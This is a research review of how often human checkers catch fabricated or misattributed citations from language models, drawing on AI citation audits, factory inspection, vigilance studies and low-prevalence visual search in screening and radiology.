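# How often human checkers catch fabricated and misattributed AI citations

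## What counts as a bad citation and how a catch rate is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write legal briefs and literature reviews with references, but some of the references are wrong. A model may cite an article that does not exist, or cite a real article for something it does not contain. The usual safeguard is a person assigned to check the sources, and how well this works depends on how often that person finds a bad reference and acts on it. Researchers have measured this, or something close to it, in settings ranging from factories to courtrooms. Comparing their results requires consistent definitions, because a reference classed as "hallucinated" in one study can be classed as "inaccurate" in another.

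### Fabricated and misattributed citations

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, or combines a title, authors and identifier that do not all belong to the same real work. An identifier is a code, such as a DOI, that leads to a particular publication online. A misattributed citation refers to a real work that does not support the statement it is cited for.

A paper accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained a fabricated citation. It cited an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and gave a journal, volume and page range, but the journal never published the article. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of misattribution in which the source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the citing sentence says 50%.

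The Smith and Doe article is one of 100 fabricated citations that *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts by their most visible fault. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the accepted NeurIPS papers, and its staff confirmed the 100 fabrications in 53 of them.

| Kind of failure | Share | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | No part matches a real work | The Smith and Doe article |
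| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real details mixed with false ones | MuSR, a real paper on reasoning tests, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier leads to a different paper | A paper on "few-shot learning with EFL" whose preprint number opens something else |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | Template text left unfilled | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
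| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A title that suits the field but belongs to no work | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to "Nanda, N." |

Ansari also gave every citation a second code and concluded that all 100 combined several faults, partly because the coding scheme called for two codes per citation. In 29 cases the second fault was a hijacked identifier, so a checker who clicks the link sees a real article and may well stop there. Ansari coded the cases alone, and the sample includes only citations that GPTZero's software could flag, which excludes misattributed citations altogether.

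The high share of complete inventions probably reflects that software too. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the references of 50 survey papers on language models and found 13 fabricated ones. Nine were "chimeric", İlter's word for pieces of real publications combined into one that does not exist. One entry cited Self-Refine, a real paper, under its correct preprint number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but software that looks for untraceable references will mostly find complete inventions, while someone who reads the entries will find more chimeric ones.

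The line between a sloppy reference and a fabricated one is partly convention. Two wrong key details are enough to make the MuSR entry in the table a hallucination under the rule in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational-linguistics conferences. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* has a milder category, "inaccurate", for any reference whose original a reader can still identify. The MuSR entry's title and authors belong to no single real work, so it counts as fabricated in the sense defined above. Published rates follow each study's own rule, which accounts for some of the disagreement between them.

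Misattributed citations vary at least as much. Liu and colleagues distinguish nine kinds, including a changed number, a reversed finding, a swapped name, a claim broader than the source (a study of Twitter cited for all social media) and a source that supports only part of the sentence. When two annotators independently sorted the same examples, their kappa was 0.76 on one batch of 15 and 0.63 on another of 49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even researchers who have the right passage disagree on some cases, so the correct answers used to score a checker are less certain for misattributed citations than for works that plainly do not exist.

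### The steps of a check

A full check of one citation has five steps: search for the title, match the authors and identifier, open the work, find the passage, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, a proposal for medical journals, recommends that editors make much the same checks in three layers: that the work exists, that its details are right, and that it supports the claim.

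Searching for the title exposes references that are completely invented. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers tried Google Scholar, then the author list, then the full title, then four more databases, and finally the journal's volume and issue. The search stops once the reference is found, so an invented one requires every step. The closest measure of how long this takes is from *CiteME* (2024), in which experts read an excerpt from a paper and had to find the work it cited. They succeeded 69.7% of the time and took 38.2 seconds on average. A checker who already has the title should find a real work faster than that, but should take longer to conclude that a work does not exist.

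Matching the authors and the identifier against the record exposes corrupted and hijacked entries, which made up 31 of Ansari's 100. The checker has to compare the details, not just follow the link. For two of İlter's nine chimeric references, the identifier opened the paper that the entry distorted, which seemed to confirm the citation. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Nobody seems to have timed this step separately, but it probably takes seconds once the record is on the screen.

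Opening the cited work catches few bad citations by itself, but the check can't continue without it. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) describe software they built to fetch the full text of every reference in a manuscript. It succeeded for 57.6% of 992 references, with 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 failures, 231 had no free copy anywhere, and another 113 had a free copy that the software missed. A person with access to a university library will get further, but a person without it can't check a good part of the list for misattribution. Access limits checks of legal citations too. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) points out that a database lookup is enough to expose a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but finding a wrong page reference, a misquotation or a misrepresented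 ruling requires the opinion itself, and many opinions are behind paywalls.

Checkers expose misattribution by finding the passage and judging it, which is slow. Two studies of similar tasks give a rough idea of the time involved. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), the 22 participants used software to help them check claims in data-driven articles, and reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), readers familiar with AI papers answered questions about inconsistencies in a paper, and their median time was 169 seconds with the whole document open.

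These times allow an estimate for a whole manuscript. The manuscripts that Mocan and colleagues ran through their software had a median of 39 references and about 60 cited claims. At 38 seconds a title, looking up every reference would take around 25 minutes. Checking every claim against its source, at 169 seconds to four minutes each, would take roughly three to four hours. The timings come from other tasks, so the totals could be well off, but checking claims clearly takes several times as long as looking up references. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) accordingly check support for claims selectively and rank it below judging a paper's novelty.

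### The catch rate

A checker can fail to look, fail to see, or fail to act, so the catch rate is a product:

catch rate = coverage × detection rate × action rate

Coverage is the share of citations that the checker looks up. The detection rate is the share of bad citations looked up that the checker recognises as bad. The action rate is the share of recognised bad citations that the checker reports or corrects.

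Suppose a report has 100 citations, ten of them bad, and an editor looks up half. On average, that half includes five of the bad ones. The editor recognises four of the five (80%) and removes three of those four (75%), leaving one in because the deadline is close. The catch rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30, and seven bad citations are printed. Looking up every citation with the same imperfect detection would raise the rate to 60%, while perfect detection in the half looked up would raise it only to 37.5%.

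The arithmetic assumes that the editor looks up bad citations as often as sound ones. An editor who is good at spotting suspicious entries catches more than the formula predicts, and one who skips every entry with a familiar author may catch fewer, since corrupted references often name real researchers. A single catch rate for fabricated and misattributed citations can also mislead, because an editor who searches for every title but doesn't read the sources may catch most of the fabricated ones and will catch practically none of the misattributed ones.

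Checkers can also fail to act on a problem they have noticed. In the survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 60% of researchers said that when an AI tool gives them a citation with a broken link or DOI, they assume the work exists and look for it by hand. Another 2.7% said they keep the citation and delete the DOI.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists who study how people search for rare faults use a few more terms. A hit is a bad item that the checker marks as bad, and a miss is one the checker passes. A false alarm is a sound item that the checker marks as bad. Prevalence is the share of items that are bad. The decision criterion is how much evidence the checker needs before calling an item bad.

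A more suspicious checker flags citations on less evidence, and so catches more bad ones but also raises more false alarms, without being any better at telling good from bad. Software shows the same trade-off. When *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compared tools on 104 references, 33 of them bad, RefChecker and CheckIfExist found more of the bad ones than HalluCiteChecker, but they also flagged many real ones, which HalluCiteChecker did less often. People's willingness to accept an answer can also depend on what they are shown. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles, with 30% of the facts wrong on average. Participants who saw a language model's explanation of each answer, instead of the article or passages from it, relied more on the answers and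 caught fewer of the errors.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common bad references are. Suppose a checker flags 90% of bad references and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 references are bad, it raises 270 correct flags and 35 false alarms. If 14 of 10,000 are bad, it raises about 13 correct flags and 499 false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) concludes that language models are useful as citation checkers where bad references are common, or where a person sorts out the false alarms afterwards.

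The second set of citations is realistic. İlter's first audit, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in those 50 survey papers could not be traced to a source. The corrected version, from November 2026, reported that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. Most of the original flags came from software that misread PDF files, and none of them was for a fabricated reference.

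### How often current models produce bad references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of 2026, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, collected in April and July 2026, 55.4% named a paper that no index contained. The rate varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated a reference in 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the prompts, and when it did answer, it fabricated the reference 21.3% of the time.

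For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were right in every detail. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. When a model named a real paper, the usual error was to give the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Topaz and colleagues do not count such references as fabricated, so a stricter definition would raise the fabrication rates. But 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so they may be harder than ordinary text.

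Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and found fabrication rates from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). All ten models' rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones. The rates depend heavily on the matching rule. With a looser match, Haiku's rate fell to 22.8%. An automated spot check classified 71 of 75 such loose matches as real works, so the lower figures are probably closer to the true rates.

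Models that search the web make a different mix of errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems, most of which were from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate, and Google's deep research agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest. The archive has gaps, so a few of those pages may once have existed. Dead links are easy to repair. Once the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

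The links in AI citations usually work, but the cited pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports from web searches. In the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 76.8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.7% for GPT-5.4 and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini. More searching lowered the rate of support. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

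The true rate of misattribution is likely lower than these numbers imply, because the language model that judged the claims failed any it was uncertain about, and the method applied each citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Even if the rate is much lower, the typical bad citation from a model with web search is a working link to a relevant page that does not contain the claim, and only the slow steps of a check will expose it. The figures do not cover models released since these tests.

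### Why finished documents show lower rates

İlter's 0.14% is far below 35%, and a *Lancet* audit summarised by Tay, a data-services librarian, found only about one fabricated reference in 24,000 across biomedical papers. The gap arises partly because researchers running a prompting test request a reference every time, whether or not the model can supply a real one. When Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, 3,030 answers contained no formal citation. Most references in a finished paper presumably come from the authors' own reading, which reduces the share a model contributed, and some authors look up the model's references and delete those that fail the check.

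Audits of finished papers also count only some bad citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looks only for titles that match no record and counts only the excess over the level before chatbots. This method misses many hybrids and all misattributed citations. Averages also hide clustering. Two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found, so most checkers face a prevalence of zero and a few face a much higher one.

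Measuring a catch rate requires a known number of bad items at the start. Nobody knows how many of the printed references a model proposed, so the gap between the third of references that models invent and the one in 700 that survives into print doesn't show that people catch nearly all of them. The oldest measurements that start from a known number of bad items come from factories.

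## Factory inspectors and the decline of attention over time

Factory inspectors, like reference checkers, examine an item and decide whether to pass or reject it. In *Visual inspection* (2012), Judi See, a human-factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed research on inspection dating back to the 1950s. According to her summary in the slides for a later project, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), error rates of 20% to 30% were common, inspectors passed bad parts more often than they rejected good ones, and no defect was caught by every inspector.

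That range applies to complex inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, traces it to work by Drury and Fox in 1975, and puts the minimum error rate for very simple accept-or-reject tasks at about one in a thousand. At the other extreme, inspectors using liquid penetrant testing, in which a liquid seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible, find only around half of the defects.

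### Two experiments with working inspectors

See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* was the first study to measure how reliably inspectors check nuclear weapons parts. In the experiment, 82 inspectors checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones.

The conditions favoured accurate inspection. According to See's 2014 slides, the parts were small foil tabs from components critical to detonation and safety, and the plan was to recruit only people with at least a year of regular inspection work. Each inspector trained until reaching 90% accuracy, then examined 100 tabs, followed by 40 more that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. They took about a minute per tab. In the preliminary data, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% for some defect types to 90% for others.

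An older experiment at IBM is closer to ordinary factory work. In *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973), nine experienced inspectors examined trays of computer chips under a microscope, each at her normal speed of a few seconds per chip. The researchers knew which chips were flawed, 18% of the total. The inspectors passed 23% of the flawed chips and rejected only 2% of the good ones.

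The Sandia inspectors had the higher detection rate, but they were not better at telling good parts from bad. Psychologists measure that ability as sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the checker is guessing. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for the Sandia inspectors and 2.75 for the IBM inspectors. The two groups inspected different parts, so these figures don't show which group was better, but they do mean that the Sandia inspectors' 85% hit rate depended on being very willing to reject parts. An editor with the same hit and false-alarm rates, checking 39 references that include one bad one, would query about 13 sound references and still have a 15% chance of missing the bad one.

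Schoonard and colleagues also varied how fast the inspectors worked. When they worked twice as fast as normal, they missed 29.6% of flawed chips. When they slowed down, they missed 17.0% on average, and it made little difference whether they took one and a half or three times as long as normal.

| Flaw in the chip | Missed at normal speed | Missed at slower speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Too little clearance at the edge | 6.4% | 3.6% |
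| Mechanical damage | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| Solder drop missing, shrunken or misplaced | 24.1% | 18.0% |
| Flawed coating | 40.2% | 30.2% |
| Features touching, or one too narrow | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| All flawed chips | 23.2% | 17.0% |

Some of the misses depend on what counts as a defect. The researchers had marked 27 of the 990 chips as borderline before the test, and without those the miss rate at normal speed falls from 23.2% to 16.5%. But inspectors also failed to notice more than half of the touching and narrowed features, which needed little judgement once seen, and extra time helped only modestly.

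### The claim that full inspection is 80% effective

Quality managers often say that inspecting every item catches 80% of the defects, and tend to credit Joseph Juran, who wrote a standard handbook on quality control. The credit is hard to confirm. In *100% Inspection*, a post on a forum for quality professionals, RCW asked for the source of the figure after hearing it from an auditor. Nobody replied with a reference. One person said the original study concerned "highly technical circuit boards" and that the number would not apply to checking whether refrigerators are red. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* gives Juran's figure as about 87%. Lean Blog's *Proof That 100% Inspection Is Knot 100% Effectiv in Book Editing* (2011) tentatively credits a related saying, without the 80%, to another quality expert, W. Edwards Deming.

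The 80% figure has better support than its attribution. IBM's inspectors caught 77% of defects and Sandia's caught 85%, and See uses 80% as the industry average. It is a fair rough figure for experienced people doing a difficult visual task, but a poor guide to any particular defect, because the same IBM inspectors caught 94% of one kind of flaw and 44% of another.

Some measured rates may also be too high because of how factories count misses. The formula that A Lean Journey attributes to Juran divides the number of true defects the first inspector found by the total found in two inspections, which leaves out defects that both inspections missed. If a batch has 100 defects, and the first inspector finds 80 and the second finds 16 of the remaining 20, the formula gives 80/96, or 83%, when the true rate is 80%. The IBM and Sandia experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers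 chose the defective parts in advance.

Forum members also disagreed about whether a second inspector helps. If two inspectors each catch 80% of defects and their errors are independent, at least one of them will catch a given defect 96% of the time. One member concluded that the two would catch only 64%, which is the chance that both catch it. Schoonard and colleagues rejected the assumption of independence because all nine inspectors gave the same verdict on 79% of the chips. At Sandia, See had a second inspector re-examine the parts that the first had been unsure about, and found that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to raise accuracy. Two people checking references are also likely to miss the same errors, such as a corrupted entry whose identifier opens a real paper.

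### Mackworth's clock

These figures are averages over a session, and a tired inspector might do worse at the end than at the beginning. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem to find the best length for a shift. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the task looked easy but was difficult because the operators had to keep it up.

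Mackworth's test used a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. Royal Air Force observers had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They detected fewer of these double jumps after the first half hour of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that he also tried several remedies. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. This suggests that telling people to be careful may not improve their checking.

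### Why detection falls

One explanation is that sustained watching is stressful and demanding, so it exhausts attention and performance suffers. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls accounts of this kind resource depletion theories. The decline is largest when events come quickly or when the watcher has to compare each event with a remembered standard, which supports this explanation. The benefit of a half-hour break also fits, but the telephone call fits less well because it broke the monotony without providing much rest.

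Boredom would explain the call more easily. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews the inspection literature and describes an experiment by Belt in which the same people did a laboratory vigilance task and a realistic simulation of factory inspection. Their performance declined on the vigilance task but held steady on the simulated inspection. Judging by their comments, Belt thought the inspection motivated them more. But if motivation is the cause, the failure of Mackworth's exhortations suggests that an instruction can't motivate people in the same way.

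It is also possible that people see as well as before but become more reluctant to report what they see. If their decision criterion has become stricter in this way, hits and false alarms should fall together while d′ stays the same. Broadbent and Gregory found a stable d′ in two experiments in the 1960s, although hits did not fall in the first, so it had no real decrement to explain. Baddeley and Colquhoun also found no change in d′ when people watched rows of disks for one that was slightly too large, while hits and false alarms both tended to fall. By the early 1970s, a review by Swets listed more than ten studies in which d′ did not fall.

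Jane Mackworth and Taylor, by contrast, found that d′ fell over the session. Their observers watched for a brief pause in the movement of a clock hand, and d′ fell even when a forced-choice design made the criterion irrelevant. Five later studies by Mackworth or Taylor found a similar decline with the same kind of clock. Klein and Feltmate point out that these observers responded about every five seconds, compared with once a minute or less in Broadbent and Gregory's first study. Early researchers suspected that fast tasks reduce sensitivity, while slow ones mostly shift the criterion.

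The fourth possibility, which Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963, is that people sometimes daydream or glance away and report nothing for a while. Such lapses are hard to tell apart from the other causes. If a watcher with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate stops attending for a quarter of the session, the rates for the whole session fall to 60% and 3.75%. The d′ calculated from those rates drops from 2.5 to 2.0 and the criterion appears stricter, although neither changed while the person was watching.

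Recent work has not settled what causes the decline, partly because many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion reliably (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline comes from a strategic change in criterion, which depends on motivation and effort. On the evidence here, a stricter criterion and lapses probably explain much of the decline, with a real loss of sensitivity in fast tasks where the signal appears only briefly.

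### Checkers who set their own pace

A reference stays on the page, so the checker can look at it for as long as necessary, go back to it, and search for the work in a database. This rules out the kind of miss that Mackworth measured, in which a brief signal disappeared before the observer noticed it. Studies of people who control their own pace are a better guide to citation checking, and most of them show no drop in detection over time.

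The IBM inspectors showed no change in accuracy within a half-day session or across four half-days. Their work was not fully self-paced, because a device kept them to their usual speed, but each chip stayed in view until they decided. Embrey cites a 1969 claim that nobody had demonstrated a vigilance decrement in an industrial setting. Embrey also cites two experiments in which self-paced inspection was better than externally paced inspection.

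The largest test, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. The specialists were doing their normal jobs and chose their own speed and breaks. About 1% of the women had a cancer that either screening or later symptoms revealed. The share of cancers the specialists detected did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours.

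The share of women whom readers recalled for further tests did fall, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. In one arm of the trial, two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so a cluster of difficult cases at the start is unlikely to explain the pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change to a stricter criterion for recall and shorter searches. English readers start out recalling so many women that they can become stricter without missing more cancers.

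A checker with less margin for error may miss more as a session goes on. In a Norwegian screening programme, where 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session and detected cancers fell by 5%. The 5% drop is small, and it is uncertain because the study did not randomise the order of cases and left out missed cancers.

### What carries over to references

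Time on task should have little effect on looking up titles. By the estimate in the previous section, an editor can search for every reference in a typical manuscript in about 25 minutes, and the performance of Mackworth's observers declined after half an hour. Checking every claim against its source takes three to four hours, which is longer than the two-hour limit on continuous visual inspection that See and colleagues cite from earlier work. However, the mammogram study is a reason to doubt that a fixed limit helps people who can pause when they like.

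The speeding up and the stricter criterion probably carry over to citation checking. An editor at the thirtieth reference may stop once the title looks right, without checking the author names. Lapses would take a different form, though. A radar operator whose attention lapses misses whatever appears on the screen, while an editor who loses patience skips the remaining lookups, which reduces the number of references checked more than the share of errors caught among them. Nobody seems to have followed people through a long reference list to see whether either happens.

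Mackworth could also give his observers feedback, but an editor who passes a fabricated reference usually hears nothing about it. If software takes over the searching, the editor's role may become more like that of Mackworth's observers. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor, and that vigilance effects may then become more pronounced.

The miss rates need more adjustment before they apply to citations. An inspector of foil tabs has to judge by eye, with no record to consult, whereas a title search gives a nearly yes-or-no answer. Checkers who run the search should therefore catch more than 80% of completely invented references. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is more like judging a crease in foil, so a miss rate of 20% to 30% seems plausible, though no factory study can establish that.

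Factory figures also apply to inspectors who examine every item, whereas an editor may look up only some of the references. Nearly one in five of the chips the IBM inspectors saw were flawed, while fabricated references are rare in finished papers.

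## Baggage screeners and targets that are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is as easy to see as before. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, made the effect well known with a simulation of baggage screening. Untrained volunteers looked for a target in arrays of objects somewhat like X-rayed luggage and reported whether it was there. They could look for as long as they wanted, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the arrays held one, and 30% when 1% of them did.

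Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment in which 20 young adults searched for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among toys, birds, clothes, fruit and vegetables. Fleck and Mitroff asked participants to treat the task like airport security, warned them that tools would be rare, and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. Despite the warning, among the ten people who worked under the usual rules, misses rose from 10% when half of the arrays held a tool to 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did.

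### A stricter criterion

The leading explanation, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, is that as targets become rarer, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target.

A stricter criterion could produce the whole 2005 result without any loss of ability. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 3 checks 10,000 bags, 100 of which hold a threat. With a loose criterion, the screener misses 7% of the threats (7 bags) and stops 6.4% of the harmless bags (about 630). With a stricter criterion, the same screener misses 30% of the threats (30 bags) and stops 0.7% of the harmless bags (about 66). The stricter criterion leads to far fewer mistakes overall, so it makes sense to use it unless a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does at an airport.

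The evidence for a shift in criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40% to 60% of displays held a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*; 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower (−0.11 to 0.37), which is not a reliable change. The criterion shift was no smaller in professionals than in novices.

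The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and the analysis left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because data were missing.

The shift was also about 0.97 larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Some experiments find no effect of rarity without feedback. In one cited by Caruso and colleagues, people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even widen a category as its members become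 rare, counting things they would previously have left out.

Editors rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies that give it constantly may overstate the effect on them. But Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, perhaps because they had told people how rare the tools would be. An editor who believes that fabricated references are rare may also become less suspicious without feedback.

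### Giving up sooner

Eye tracking can distinguish targets that searchers never look at from targets they look at but fail to recognise. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) review eye-tracking studies of baggage images in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and call the first kind of miss a failure of guidance and the second a failure of decision-making.

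Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report how often each kind of miss occurred. Participants searched displays of 24 letters for either of two targets, each of which appeared in 10% of the displays. They had looked at an average of 16.5 letters before correctly answering that there was no target. They missed 32% of the targets. In about 18% of the displays with a target they never looked at it, and in roughly another 14% they looked at it but still answered "absent". The experiment had no condition with frequent targets, so it doesn't show how much each kind of miss increases when targets are rare.

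People who search longer tend to do better at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. The correlation between a student's accuracy and the time they took before answering "absent" was 0.79. But forcing people to slow down doesn't necessarily help, and in several experiments it did little or nothing. Someone who has already decided that a bag is harmless can wait out the delay without searching any further.

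Fleck and Mitroff suspected instead that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They let their other ten participants correct the previous answer, and this group missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of tools as the tools became rarer. If this explanation is right, the effect should largely vanish for editors, who can always go back to a reference. But Peltier and Becker report that two other groups tried the correction key and still found the effect, and that one of the original researchers later published evidence of it too. Mistaken keypresses probably explain some misses in fast tasks but few in slow ones.

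### Radiologists and airport officers

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about missing a hammer. The best test with professionals is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added mammograms. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

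The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That is plausible, but people also tend to be careful when they know someone is scoring them, and an editor's ordinary work is more like the clinic. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists found that prevalence did not affect their accuracy, but accuracy here meant the ability to tell diseased from healthy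 cases. A later analysis of the same data found a change in their confidence ratings that fits a shift in criterion.

American airport officers also show the effect in experiments, according to Becker and colleagues. Their job differs from a laboratory search in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. Donnelly and colleagues note that screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image, in which objects overlap and show through one another. Screeners can also reject a bag because they can't rule out a threat, and a colleague then searches it by hand. A false alarm therefore takes a few minutes and lengthens the queue.

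The most alarming figure for baggage screening is a 95% miss rate, which Peltier and Becker cite alongside the laboratory results. It comes from a 2015 ABC News report on covert tests in which Department of Homeland Security investigators got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests scored the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and not just the officer at the X-ray screen. In one case, officers patted down an investigator who had set off an alarm and missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The tests can't show the effect of rarity because they included no comparison with officers who met banned items often, and they don't provide a false-alarm rate. They are evidence that checkpoints let through people who are trying to beat them, but they give a poor estimate of how often a screener overlooks a gun on the screen.

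The phone game Airport Scanner, in which players look for 78 illegal items in simulated luggage, provides data on targets too rare for most laboratories to study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may not have known some of the rarest items well, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The analysis, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, covers millions of searches and suggests that the frequency of each kind of target matters, not just the frequency of targets overall. An editor who occasionally meets an invented reference may still be unprepared for a hijacked identifier, which is rarer.

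### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a simulated baggage search, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Peltier and Becker report that the only change that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, to a long run of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of them with a target, plus 50 extra trials with feedback. The extra trials were either grouped in one burst or scattered through the session as "probe trials", each with a known target. Both versions improved detection by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. False alarms may have stayed low because people rarely mistake an L for a T, whereas the 2007 participants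 were looking for guns and knives in bags.

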